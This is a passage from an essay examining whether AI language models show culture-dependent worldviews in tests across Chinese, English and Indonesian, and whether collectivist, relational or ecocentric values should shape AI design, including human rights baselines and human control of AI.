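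Sun and Wang therefore wrote new items, 30 to 60 for each of four main experiments. They used them to test four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3) in both languages. The table shows how much the average score changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, and which models' scores changed by a statistically reliable amount.

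| Question | Average change in Chinese | Higher in Chinese | Lower in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is this situation to improve? (0–1) | +0.005 | DeepSeek, Qwen | None |
| Did personality or circumstances cause this behavior? (1–7) | +0.023 | Qwen | GPT, ERNIE |
| Is this conclusion acceptable? (yes or no) | 0 | None | None |
| How will this relationship develop? (1–7) | −0.004 | GPT | Kimi |

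Seven of the roughly thirty comparisons were reliable. Chance alone would produce one or two, so language probably does affect some models a little. But four of the seven scores rose and three fell, and GPT's rose in one experiment and fell in another. A steady cultural outlook would not produce that pattern. In the first experiment, adding a sentence about how people grow and change raised the ratings by 0.165, about thirty times as much as switching languages did.

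These results are evidence against a large effect of language across all models and questions. They are much weaker evidence that Lu and colleagues' findings were wrong, because several features of the new experiments could have hidden an effect.

In the experiment on personality and circumstances, Sun and Wang told every model, in both languages, to answer as an "average Chinese person". According to Lu and colleagues, an instruction of that kind makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. If so, Sun and Wang should have found almost no difference between the languages, which is what they found overall. They also report only one score for each model and language. If that score averages the ratings for personality and circumstances, a shift from one to the other would cancel out.

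Sun and Wang's published sample prompt told models not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating when a scenario lacked detail. But the disputed effect is largely what a model assumes when details are missing. Asking for reasons may also have evened out the answers, since a model that must justify each rating from the scenario has less room to answer out of habit.

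The first experiment, which Sun and Wang designed to replace three questionnaires about individuals and groups, also has a problem. Its sample item describes two people in conflict and asks how likely their relationship is to improve. The answer reveals little about whether someone would put her family's wishes ahead of her own. The new experiments therefore hardly tested for interdependence, except in an extra task with four items that used pairs of circles. In that task, only ERNIE's choices changed with the language.

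Sun and Wang complain that questionnaires written for people assume a self, which a language model lacks. Zhang and Lu agree that models don't have a culture in the way people do, and attribute the pattern to the text the models learned from. The exact cause is harder to identify. Chinese writing may contain more praise of families, the models may split the two languages into pieces differently, or the translated items may differ slightly in meaning.

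*Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* illustrates the translation problem. It covers seven downloadable models, one of which gave no complete set of English answers on the two qualities discussed here. On average, the other six rated humans well above AI for emotional perceptiveness in English, while the seven rated the two about equally in Chinese. The Chinese phrase, *shàn jiě rén yì*, is closer to "considerate" than to "sensitive to emotions", so the models may have answered a different question. Poor translation can't explain every difference, though. The wording for intrinsic worth matched, and the models rated humans above AI in both languages, but the gap was only a little over half as wide in Chinese, a difference that was only just statistically reliable.

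*Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the original study, declined Sun and Wang's reply because it did not think the reply challenged the conclusions strongly enough. The two teams also used different generations of models, so an effect that was real in GPT-4 may have faded by GPT-4.1. To settle the dispute, someone would have to run the original items on old and new models, once with plain prompts and once with Sun and Wang's instructions. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that language can change such answers, but nobody can safely predict in which direction for a new model.

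### Does it matter who built the model?

A Chinese company's assistant may express a more interdependent view of the person than an American company's, regardless of the language people use with it. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice tests to versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot. They found that the models largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of the culture behind their training text.

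Tan and colleagues then had people work with the models. People who used a model from their own culture produced more useful solutions to local problems, though not more original ones, and they had no such advantage on global problems. A field study with reports from supervisors and their subordinates gave similar results. The advantage may come from local knowledge as easily as from a shared view of the person. For example, a model that gives accurate advice about Chinese wedding gifts will help a Chinese shopkeeper whether or not its answers reflect a view of him as part of a larger whole.

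Hu and colleagues used newer models, GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, and added tasks with pictures. They ran each task 100 times for each combination of model and language. On a sorting task with items such as seagull, sky and dog, GPT-4o scored 8.10 for pairing things by relation and ERNIE scored 6.04, so the American model looked more "East Asian" than the Chinese one. The picture tasks gave conflicting results. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 included an average of 11.5 objects when drawing a landscape and Baidu's iRAG included 8.1, although in human studies East Asians add more context. But when the models described a scene in words, ERNIE mentioned 12.3 objects and GPT-4o mentioned 8.7.

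On the sorting task, averaging the two models also hid opposite effects of language. The average score was almost the same with Chinese and English prompts (7.10 and 7.04). But GPT-4o scored higher in Chinese than in English (8.90 against 7.30), as Lu and colleagues would predict, while ERNIE scored lower in Chinese (5.30 against 6.78). When the models explained a worker's lateness, Chinese prompts shifted the ratings as predicted, but by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

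Hu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "machine culture" of their own, but that name suggests more unity than they found. A simpler interpretation is that each model has many separate habits, and that habits which go together in people need not go together in a model. This fits an early test in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023), where ChatGPT gave holistic answers to a thinking-style questionnaire and a sorting task but did not clearly lean either way on a questionnaire about the self. Hu and colleagues also tested only one Chinese and one American system on each task, so the differences between them may have nothing to do with their countries.

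The choice of pictures also affects the result. In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o tended to describe pictures more holistically in Japanese than in English. Within the Japanese descriptions, 73 per cent were holistic for pictures from Japanese cultural collections, 47 percentage points more than for a standard set of photographs.

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) compared the values of Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 using Schwartz's theory, which Dornhoff and colleagues applied to German and Ecuadorian pupils. Each model read 40 short portraits of people and rated how similar each person was to itself. All three gave high ratings to people who care for others and for the wider world. DeepSeek gave lower ratings than the other two to people who seek power and success, which fits the idea of a collectivist model.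 But it rated people who care for others no higher than the other two did.

DeepSeek's explanations suggest that its ratings were also low because it didn't accept questions about itself. Its explanation for one portrait, of someone who wants to impress others, begins, "As an AI, I don't have personal goals". Gemini rated the same portrait "a little like me" on the grounds that people do evaluate its performance. This difference in how the two systems treated a question about themselves has little to do with collectivism.

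Training a model to be a pleasant assistant can also distort such tests. In English, ERNIE gave the highest possible score for calm, pleasant feelings in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the stage of training in which human raters reward helpful answers. They may be right, but they didn't compare ERNIE with a version trained without that stage.

### Individualist advice in fluent Indonesian

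An American anthropology professor describes in The Jakarta Post how a friend asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. ChatGPT answered in faultless Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries. The professor thought advice from Indonesians would usually give more weight to consensus and the family as a whole.

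The anthropologist then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages. Their answers about education (*pendidikan* in Indonesian) centred on personal autonomy, critical thinking and the job market, and largely left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian traditions emphasise. Another test used the word *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as "shame", but it also covers an awareness of one's place among other people, which someone might feel after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when asked to define *malu*, but when the word merely appeared in a scenario, all three treated it as a private emotion. One typical answer recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

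The article doesn't report how many prompts the anthropologist used, and it doesn't compare the models' advice with what Indonesians of different ages would tell a friend. A student in Jakarta might be glad to hear that he can say no to his uncle. The *malu* result is still informative because ignorance can't explain it. The models could describe the word's social meaning but didn't apply it when it was relevant.

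Hu and colleagues report that earlier audits often found models closest to the values of English-speaking Western countries, which fits the Indonesian evidence. Lu and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well, since their models' answers changed with the language. One explanation is that Indonesian is much scarcer in training data than Chinese, which Lu and colleagues chose partly because models have learned from so much of it. The anthropologist prefers a different explanation, citing Oxford research that found models do their main reasoning in English and translate at the end. If that were the only cause, GPT-4 should have given the same answers in Chinese as in English.

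Who built a model may affect its advice more than its answers to puzzles. According to the anthropologist, Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a disagreement at work, while Western ones recommend correcting the colleague directly but in private. If so, the Chinese models offer one version of harmony, but not the one Yan Ying defended to his duke.

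### Ratings and conduct

The case of *malu* shows one reason why a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what it tells a user. Another reason is the format of the prompt. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell as evidence that changing the format can alter a model's answers by more than human cultures differ. If listing the options in reverse order moved a model from the American average on collectivism to the Taiwanese one, a designer could learn almost nothing from its original score about how it treats users in either place.

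The questions in a questionnaire are also about the model itself, while users mostly ask about their own lives. A model could agree that people should stick with their group through difficulties and still tell the woman to sell her land. Segerer cites work by Khamassi and colleagues in which models discussed values coherently when asked directly, but seemed to miss violations of those values in realistic situations.

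Researchers can test a model's conduct cheaply by sending it the woman's question in hundreds of wordings and formats, in several languages, with and without her nationality. Readers who know the cultures concerned could then judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers could also see how much the advice varies from one wording to the next, which they would miss if they looked only at an average.

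### Do models put humans above nature?

Cultural tests of AI models have mostly examined relations between people. *Nature is resource, playground, and gift* (Gould, Demarest and colleagues, 2024) examined relations with nature, but in word2vec, an older language tool that can't hold a conversation. Word2vec had learned from roughly 100 billion words of Google News, probably all published by 2013. It represents each word as a list of 300 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can compare relationships between words by comparing the differences between their lists. For example, the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is similar to the difference between those for "king" and "queen".

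Gould and colleagues took twelve relationships from scholarly writing and measured which came closest, in news text, to the relationship between nature and people. Resource and user came first by a wide margin, followed by playground and child, with gift and receiver only slightly behind. In the IPBES assessment's terms, the text mainly expressed "living from nature". The result for gift and receiver is more surprising, because a gift calls for gratitude and perhaps something in return.

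The news text came mostly from Europe and North America, so these results can't represent how people everywhere write about nature. They also don't show what a chat assistant would say, because chat models learn from a much wider range of writing, and their later training could strengthen or weaken whatever view of nature they pick up from it.

We have only hints about the chat models themselves. One portrait in Segerer's questionnaire describes a man who believes that people should care for nature, and it belongs to a group of values that all three models rated highly. But a farmer who cares for the soil only to protect next year's crop could agree with him. The downloadable models that put humans above AI were anthropocentric towards machines, but they might still give moral weight to a river.

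A better test would use cases that harm nature but no human. Suppose the woman tells an assistant that the data centre would warm the river and kill its fish, that nobody catches or even sees them, and that her siblings have dropped their objections. In a second version of the message, the river stays cool and the fish live. If the advice is the same both times, the fish's deaths did not affect it. If the advice changes, researchers would still need to find out whether the assistant objected for the sake of the fish or because it expected the developer to be fined.

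## Should these worldviews shape the values built into AI?

Suppose a test showed that an assistant gave the woman with the riverside land the same advice whether or not the data centre would kill the fish. The developer would still need a reason to change the assistant. People who want AI to reflect a holistic worldview usually argue either that many people hold such views or that the views are right. These arguments need different evidence and can lead to different designs, but writers often conflate them.

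### Representation and merit

The argument from representation is about fairness to the people who have to live with AI:

1. AI systems that govern or advise people should be justifiable to those people.
2. Many of those people see themselves as parts of a family, a people or the natural world, and think this affects what they ought to do.
3. Present systems favour a more individualist or more anthropocentric view.
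4. So developers should change their designs to make room for the views that present systems neglect.

The argument from merit is about what is true:

1. AI systems should take account of whatever matters morally.
2. Damage to relationships and to nature matters morally, and holistic traditions have described it well.
3. Ethics centred on individuals tends to miss it.
4. So developers should use what these traditions have noticed, whoever holds them.

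The argument from representation doesn't imply that the views are correct. An atheist who runs a hospital can think its chatbot should respect patients' prayers without believing that anyone hears them. The argument from merit doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. If only one forester believed that a valley's health mattered for its own sake, and he was right, an AI developer would have as much reason to listen to him as to a million people with the same view. Tasioulas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, criticises AI that aims to satisfy as many human preferences as possible. His argument is based on the variety of things that have value and the importance of fair procedures, and it would be just as strong or weak if nobody else accepted it.

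Some scholars say that Confucianism and ubuntu have values sharply different from those of the West, and conclude that the West should learn from them. *A preliminary consequential evaluation of the roles of cultures in human rights debates* (2019) replies that this conclusion doesn't follow even if the scholars have interpreted both traditions correctly, and proposes judging values by their consequences instead. The paper is right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but judging values by their consequences is itself a moral position, and Metz, for one, would reject it.

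The argument from representation rests on weaker evidence than its supporters tend to assume. Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023), in *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?*, say that the values promoted by value-sensitive design, a method for building ethics into technology, don't represent the world's population. This is plausible, but most surveys of holistic views measured feelings of closeness or duties to a group, so nobody knows how many people think they owe something to a river. Tests of chat assistants also haven't found one consistent view of the person.

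Representing people's values in AI could even work against nature. Countries where people felt closest to nature also tended to have more people who put economic growth and jobs ahead of the environment. An assistant built to reflect their views might be more likely to recommend building a data centre.

### What does a widespread belief entitle people to?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, defends in detail the idea that AI should be justifiable to the people it affects. He doubts that any current moral theory contains the whole truth. Even if someone found one that did, evidence and reasoning would not persuade everyone, because thoughtful people disagree about how to live. The philosopher John Rawls called this disagreement the fact of reasonable pluralism. A developer who built AI around one moral doctrine would therefore impose it on everyone who rejected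 it, and with a powerful technology that could amount to domination.

Gabriel mentions an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, close to ubuntu, as one reasonable candidate for guiding AI, alongside helping the worst-off and acting as a virtuous person would. He wants a fair way to choose between them and considers three. Developers could look for principles that people with different beliefs already share. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or people could decide through public discussion and votes.

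On this reasoning, holding a belief entitles people to object when a rival belief is imposed on them, but not to have their own put into effect. A user who regards a river as her ancestor can fairly object to an assistant that dismisses the idea as superstition, but she can't demand that it teach the idea to her neighbour, because the neighbour would then have the same complaint.

This limit is important because much of collectivism concerns how other people should behave. Gabriel follows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin in warning against counting such preferences automatically, because they can restrict other people's freedom. For example, a father may believe that his adult daughter should consult him before she takes a job. An assistant can help him explain to her why this matters to him. But if its designers counted his belief when deciding what the assistant should tell her, they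 would give him a say in her decision that she never agreed to.

A different problem arises when the daughter says she is happy to let her father decide. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, so her answer may reflect what she has learned to expect. Designers could easily misuse this point by treating every wish to defer as a symptom of deprivation, which would excuse them from ever taking a collectivist at her word. An assistant could instead ask her what would happen if she said no. If her father would be sad for a week, her wish to please him deserves respect, but if he would throw her out, her answer is weak evidence of her values.

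An AI adviser can serve both collectivists and individualists by giving them different answers. A system that allocates public housing has to apply the same rules to both, such as a rule on whether grandparents count as part of the household. Any such rule will conflict with some people's view of the family, and those people are owed a fair procedure.

AI could follow the principles of justice that the surrounding society already accepts. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point. Some practices are oppressive even where most people support them, and decent societies with different principles still come into conflict. AI may also be hard to divide by country, much as the internet has kept a common design despite governments' efforts to localise it. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making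 similar mistakes. A developer who heeds that warning needs some idea of what is actually right, which opinion surveys can't supply.

### Whose version of the culture?

Someone also has to say what a culture's values are. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) doubts that machine-learning researchers should have that authority. One of her examples is Kate Crawford's study of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs used to train image-recognition systems. Its "person" category had 2,833 subcategories, and a picture of a woman smiling in a bikini was labelled "slattern". The dataset's users treated such labels as neutral descriptions.

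Schmer-Galunder wants communities to have more authority over how others interpret them. She turns to anthropology, but admits that anthropologists developed many of their most influential ideas in the service of colonial governments. Members of a community also disagree with each other, as the savings-club treasurer and the tribal council showed, so giving authority to "the community" often gives more to the members who already have it.

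Cao, writing in the Hastings Law Journal, notes that people appeal to tradition and culture to defend many practices that deny women freedom and equality. Cao also objects to critics who use psychological comparisons of Westerners and East Asians to argue against universal rights. The objection is a good one. Taiwanese students may, on average, report more duty to their groups than American students do, but other people's survey answers don't take away a Taiwanese woman's claim to choose a husband.

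Wong's *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) describes two cultural excuses for violating a value. Someone can say that the local culture lacks the value, or that it has a conflicting one. A ministry buying surveillance software might say that its citizens have never cared about privacy, or that they welcome a strong state. Either statement could be true of many citizens. A reasonable check is to ask the ministry to identify people under surveillance who agree with it and could safely have disagreed.

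Respect for cultures can turn into relativism, the view that what is right depends on one's culture. This confuses two questions that Brey (2007) separates in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?* The first is whether attitudes to privacy, free information and intellectual property differ between cultures, and the second is whether moral claims need a different justification in each culture. Answering yes to the first doesn't settle the second. Ewusie (2026), in *Cross Cultural Legitimacy of Human Rights*, answers yes to both, arguing that human rights are rooted in Western values and can't easily move elsewhere. But where an idea began is a poor guide to where it applies. For example, few people think Buddhism is unsuitable for Japan because it began in India.

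Complete moral relativism would also defeat the argument from representation. If right and wrong depended entirely on culture, a Californian company whose culture approved of exporting its values would do nothing wrong by exporting them. Anyone who objects to imposed values needs at least one standard that applies to the company as well as its users.

A milder version of relativism survives this objection. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* treats relativism as a rule of thumb that keeps anthropologists alert to perspectives that challenge what they take for granted. Schmer-Galunder retells Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where men staked a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was plainly going to lose. The bets were about loyalty and saving face, though they look like bad gambling to an outsider. A budgeting assistant that took this into account would give a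 Balinese man better advice, though it might still tell him that he can't afford to lose the money.

### Human rights as a minimum

Human rights are the usual candidate if designers need a standard that applies across cultures. Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) propose them as a baseline for value alignment in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*. They cite support for human rights in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought, and note that the committee that drafted the Universal Declaration of 1948 had members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as from Western powers. Indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters, among others, have since claimed these rights.

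Prabhakaran and colleagues answer four objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Rights leave out collective goods and the fair distribution of wealth | They cover only some especially important claims, so respecting them is necessary but not sufficient |
| Morality varies between cultures | Rights are a minimal response to threats that people face in all modern states, and cultures can add to them |
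| Rights are a tool of Western power | Western states have sometimes used them that way, but anti-colonial movements have used them too |
| Rights neglect everything that isn't human | To say that human rights matter is not to say that nothing else does |

The reply about cultural variation draws on Donnelly (2007). *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* accepts that rights are relative in some senses but defends their universality in others, including the sense that different moral outlooks overlap in supporting them.

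People who reply that human rights are "necessary but not sufficient" concede a good deal to holistic critics. In their view, human rights would forbid an assistant from reporting its user's politics to the police, but wouldn't settle whether it should mention the fish. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, likewise argues that the Universal Declaration can't replace ethics. OpenGlobalRights' *Particular universals* says that the Declaration and the treaties that grew out of it contain nothing of substance about future generations.

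Other critics think the human rights baseline is itself partial. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2025) says that cultures that stress the community may not regard individual rights as very important. He also reports a complaint that people have used dignity, a value that often underlies human rights, both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. But he doesn't want cultural difference to become an excuse. He prefers to look for common ground through continuing dialogue, with human rights as one part of a wider framework. *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance* considers similar charges, that rights are too Western, individualistic, narrow and abstract, and rejects them as reasons for giving rights up.

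Coeckelbergh doubts that present politics will provide willing participants for dialogue. As he describes it, the United States and the European Union invoke human rights in their competition with China, which stresses social stability in return. His fallback is a minimal agreement on AI that states would accept out of self-interest, to avoid conflict. Such an agreement might well keep the peace, but it would represent governments, and few governments are run by people who think of a river as a relative.

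In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) suggests that different groups could agree on norms of conduct while each justified those norms from its own beliefs. For example, people who disagree about whether a patient has a self could still agree that an AI system must not reveal her records. A Kantian might support this rule out of respect for her autonomy, a follower of Metz because disclosure shows her ill-will, and a Buddhist because it would cause suffering.

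Taylor also separates the legal form of a right from the Western philosophy of the individual that usually comes with it. "I have a right to life" means more than "it is wrong to kill me", because a right gives me some control: I can in principle waive it, and I have a part in enforcing it. He thinks a society could borrow the legal form without the philosophy, or the other way round, though he suspects both would need some changes.

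Privacy causes so much trouble for relational views partly because individuals can waive their right to it. A man who gives a company his genome also reveals a good deal about his sister's, and his right to privacy lets him do this without asking her. Their family might reasonably want a say. But a family member who dissents most needs the power to enforce her own right. If the family as a whole held the right to privacy, a daughter who wanted to keep her medical records from her father might need his permission. So a design that recognised shared interests in data would still have to let her act alone in some matters. For instance, it might require several relatives' consent before releasing family data but let each of them refuse to release their own.

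Wong argues that the human rights approach needs cultural values for practical as well as philosophical reasons. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) gives one practical reason, that people more readily accept and enforce a standard that comes from within their own culture. The article also warns of a danger in using culture this way, and the ministry with its surveillance software may be an example.

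### One word, several duties

Taylor's kind of agreement is useful only if people mean the same thing by the norms they accept. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. It also found deep disagreement about what these words meant and whom they applied to. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few authors came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

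In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) looked directly for such disagreements. They interviewed 14 people from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica, Mexico and New Zealand, for 45 to 60 minutes each. All 14 knew both AI and a particular cultural setting well. They were asked to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy in their own cultural context, then to say what risks they saw and how they would govern AI.

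Participants accepted the familiar values but understood them differently. Several described privacy as something families and communities negotiate together, and one complained that privacy laws recognise only the individual. On transparency, participants cared less about technical disclosure than about being able to question a system and trust the people behind it. One described farmers who became uneasy about sharing their data after they asked how an AI tool predicted rain and nobody could explain. Participants associated fairness more with access and representation than with equal results, and one thought no system could be fair if people couldn't use it.

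Oguine and colleagues use the term "translation gaps" for differences between a framework's intended meaning and how people understand it. In one example, a participant said foreign platforms applied their own rules about nudity in a country with different laws and customs on the subject.

The study can't show how common any of these views are, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 62 people they identified, 14 completed interviews, and all were experts. Asking them to define each value "based on your cultural context" may also have encouraged them to stress differences. Some answers have little to do with culture. A farmer in Iowa would also want to know why the software expects rain, and anyone can understand a complaint about fairness from people without electricity.

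Still, the interviews suggest a weakness in agreeing on norms without agreeing on the reasons for them, because the reasons affect how people apply a norm to new cases. Two governments can both sign a principle of privacy while one thinks it protects a woman from her family and the other thinks it protects the family from outsiders. They would discover the disagreement when an AI health service had to decide whether to tell a woman's husband that she was pregnant. Negotiators could discover it earlier by trying to agree on cases like this before they agree on the principle.

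In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) is more hopeful. He finds themes such as fairness, safety and accountability across a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles, and takes this as evidence that cultures are creating a shared ethics together. But the themes come from his own reading of the database's keywords. He also observes that many of the documents refer to one another or echo each other's wording, so the agreement may partly be among the people who draft them rather than among cultures.

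### From "we are interdependent" to "we ought"

The argument from merit doesn't depend on who believes what, but its supporters have to show that holistic views get something right. Coeckelbergh argues briefly that humans are relational, interdependent and vulnerable, and that they depend heavily on the non-human world. He thinks that recognising this more deeply leads to an ethics that doesn't centre on humans, and that AI ethics should therefore consider animals and ecosystems.

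The step from depending on the river to owing it something needs a further premise, since a hospital depends on its backup generator but owes it nothing. The premise chosen determines what people owe the river.

| Added premise | What it would mean for the river | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging what people depend on harms people | Protect it as far as people need it | The river matters only as a means |
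| Whoever takes a benefit owes something back | Give something in return for the water | The generator seems to qualify too |
| My relations are part of who I am | Harming the river harms people whose identity includes it | It gives no protection to a river that nobody is attached to |
| Living things or ecosystems matter for themselves | Protect the fish even if nobody needs them | Human dependence no longer plays any part |

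Coeckelbergh also draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who thinks animals' lives can flourish or go badly much as human lives can. Her view belongs in the last row. If it is true, it is bad for a data centre to kill fish even if humans never eat fish or swim. Thinking about interdependence may help people notice the fish, but it isn't why the fish matter.

A defender of individual-centred ethics can also argue that it already covers everything that matters about relationships. Most accounts of a good life include friends and family, as Gabriel says, so a quarrel between siblings counts as a loss to each of them. On this view, developers who overlook that loss are applying their own ethics badly.

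But some harms are hard to see one person at a time. An assistant might advise each school-leaver in a mountain district to move to the city, because that is the best choice for each of them. Ten years later, there could be nobody to drive the ambulance or check on old people in winter. A review of the conversations would find nothing wrong, because no single piece of advice was bad. Someone trained to think about communities would have asked much earlier what was happening to the district. An economist could notice the same problem by adding up the effects, so the question doesn't belong to any one tradition. This doesn't weaken the argument from merit, which is about using good ideas wherever they come from.

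If a river has value apart from any person or animal, adding up the value of individual lives leaves that value out. Gabriel lists the environment's own value among the considerations that an AI devoted to human interests might overlook. Ethicists disagree about whether the environment has such value, so developers who build it into an AI are taking a side.

Doubt about such disputes may be a reason to draw on several traditions. Schmer-Galunder compares AI to the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany. Foresters planted timber trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and other countries copied the method. It took several generations for people to see that the soil had deteriorated and that the trees were more vulnerable to disease and storms. She fears that AI built on one conception of the person will similarly crowd out other conceptions.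 Coeckelbergh, following the American philosopher John Dewey, adds that if people have to learn by experiment how to live with AI, they will learn more from a variety of ideas.

This is a good reason to keep alternatives available, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A policy of preserving every idea would also preserve Dong Zhongshu's hierarchy, which placed wives at the bottom.

### Which whole, and at whose expense?

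Most people belong to several larger wholes, and these can conflict. In the riverside land example, the woman's family doesn't want her to sell. The government might want the data centre so that its citizens' records stay in the country. The river would be better off without either the data centre or the holiday houses that her siblings may be planning. An instruction to put the larger whole first would leave the decision to whoever chose which whole that was.

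Governments are well placed to do that. Coeckelbergh regards nationalism as a main obstacle to a global ethics of AI because it insists on borders and separation. Yet a nationalist may sincerely tell people that they are parts of something greater than themselves. Ranking these wholes by size doesn't help either, because the planet would then outrank every family and nation.

The American animal rights philosopher Tom Regan thought this sort of ethics endangered individuals. He criticized Aldo Leopold's maxim that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the living community. Regan argued in 1983 that, by this standard, it could be right to kill a human being to save a rare wildflower if the flower contributed more to the community, and he called the view "environmental fascism".

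J. Baird Callicott, the philosopher who has done most to develop Leopold's ideas, replied that duties to the living community add to older duties and don't cancel them. People belong to families, countries and humanity as well as to nature, and each membership brings obligations. He later proposed two rules for when these duties conflict. Duties to closer and older communities take priority, but duties to protect stronger interests override duties to protect weaker ones.

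An AI system might have to share out a river's water during a drought. Leopold's maxim alone might justify cutting off a village to save a wetland. Under Callicott's rules, the village would keep its drinking water because the villagers are closer to us and in greater need, but a golf course would lose its water. Its members are fellow citizens, but their interest in green fairways is much weaker than the wetland's need to survive.

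This resolves the wildflower case, but not harder ones. Suppose the wetland could survive only if one farmer lost her livelihood. Callicott's rules require someone to judge how strong her interest is, and she has no guarantee that the judgement will favour her. Regan wanted individuals, including animals, to have rights that don't depend on such weighing. He would also object to shooting deer to save a forest, whereas Callicott could accept it.

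Individualists can also be accused of sacrificing people. Gabriel gives the example of a society that could avert violence by making a scapegoat of an innocent person. This might serve the collective interest, but it would still be wrong, whether a person or an AI system did it. The collective interest here could simply be the sum of everyone's well-being, without any appeal to a larger whole. The scapegoat is protected by a limit on what anyone may do to her for the benefit of others.

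Human rights set limits of that kind, so a designer can let an AI system give weight to families and wetlands within them. But these limits don't protect the deer, and they mean losing even a rare wetland when it can survive only if people go without drinking water. Some ecocentric thinkers would find that loss hard to accept.

### Control and connection

Chinese respondents in Ge and colleagues' survey rated connection with AI as highly as control over it, while European Americans rated control much higher than connection. A designer might infer that an assistant for Chinese users should have more autonomy.

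The argument from representation only partly supports this, because a system has to be justifiable to everyone it affects as well as to its user. A woman in Shenzhen who likes an assistant that acts spontaneously can decide for herself whether it should choose music that way, but other people also have a stake when it can move money or write to her colleagues.

"Control" can mean at least three things: a user's power to direct her assistant, a community's power over the systems and data that affect its members, and the ability of those responsible for an AI system to correct it or shut it down. Ge and colleagues did not distinguish between these when they asked about people's control over what the AI did. Someone who wants a warm relationship with her assistant may care less about directing it from minute to minute but still want someone to be able to shut it down.

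The interviews by Oguine and colleagues support the distinction. Participants who described privacy and trust in relational terms also complained that their communities had lost power to outside companies, and asked for control over their data. They still cared about control, and their relational outlook affected who they thought should have it. None of the participants was from East Asia, so their answers can't explain the Chinese results.

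Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil of ignorance would probably insist on safety. He suggests, more tentatively, that they would also want opportunities for human control, partly to keep AI safe and partly because they value their own freedom. Someone with a strongly interdependent self might care less about her own freedom, but safety would matter as much to her as to anyone, since an AI system that nobody can stop could harm her relatives as well as her.

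Younas argues that fear of powerful AI is culturally specific. He says many traditions include stories in which mighty beings arrive among humans and people respond with moral reflection, reciprocal duties or humility instead of panic. He adds that this is no reason to dismiss real risks. But not all his examples fit. The Dajjal of Islamic tradition, for instance, is a great deceiver from whom Muslims pray for protection. And even if the examples were consistent, stories about how people have imagined powerful strangers are poor evidence about what a particular machine will do.

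Relational thinkers make a stronger point about the attitude behind control. Arista objected to picturing AI as a slave. A developer could accept her objection and still keep an off switch, just as parents hold a toddler's hand beside a busy road without thinking of the child as a tool.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also treats control as necessary but incomplete. It calls for AI that stays safe and actively supports "human and ecological flourishing". To avoid paternalism, it would have users and communities decide what goals a system pursues. For example, a man could ask his assistant to hold him to his resolution to see his mother more often, and the assistant could then remind him in a week when he would rather forget. The same reminder would be paternalistic if the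 company had decided, without telling him, that sons ought to visit more.

Their two aims can conflict. If users choose the goals and no user chooses to care about fish, the assistant has no instruction to support the river. Laukkonen and colleagues say that rejecting paternalism doesn't commit them to satisfying every preference, however inappropriate. But if no user asks the assistant to consider the river, someone else must, and that person owes the users a justification.

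### Can a relationship give a machine moral standing?

Something has moral standing if it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it, as they can a person but not a hammer. If an AI system had moral standing, people might wrong it by controlling it, however much humans benefited.

Philosophers usually decide whether a being has moral standing by looking for a property, such as the ability to feel pain. For more than a decade, Coeckelbergh and the American philosopher David Gunkel have argued for starting from relationships instead. They point out that philosophers disagree about which property matters, and that nobody can directly check whether another being is conscious. They also argue that people seldom try to check first. For example, a family will name a dog and make it part of the household without first settling what it can feel. On this view, moral standing comes from how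 people meet, talk about and live with other beings. Gunkel draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we are responsible to another person before we know anything about what they are like.

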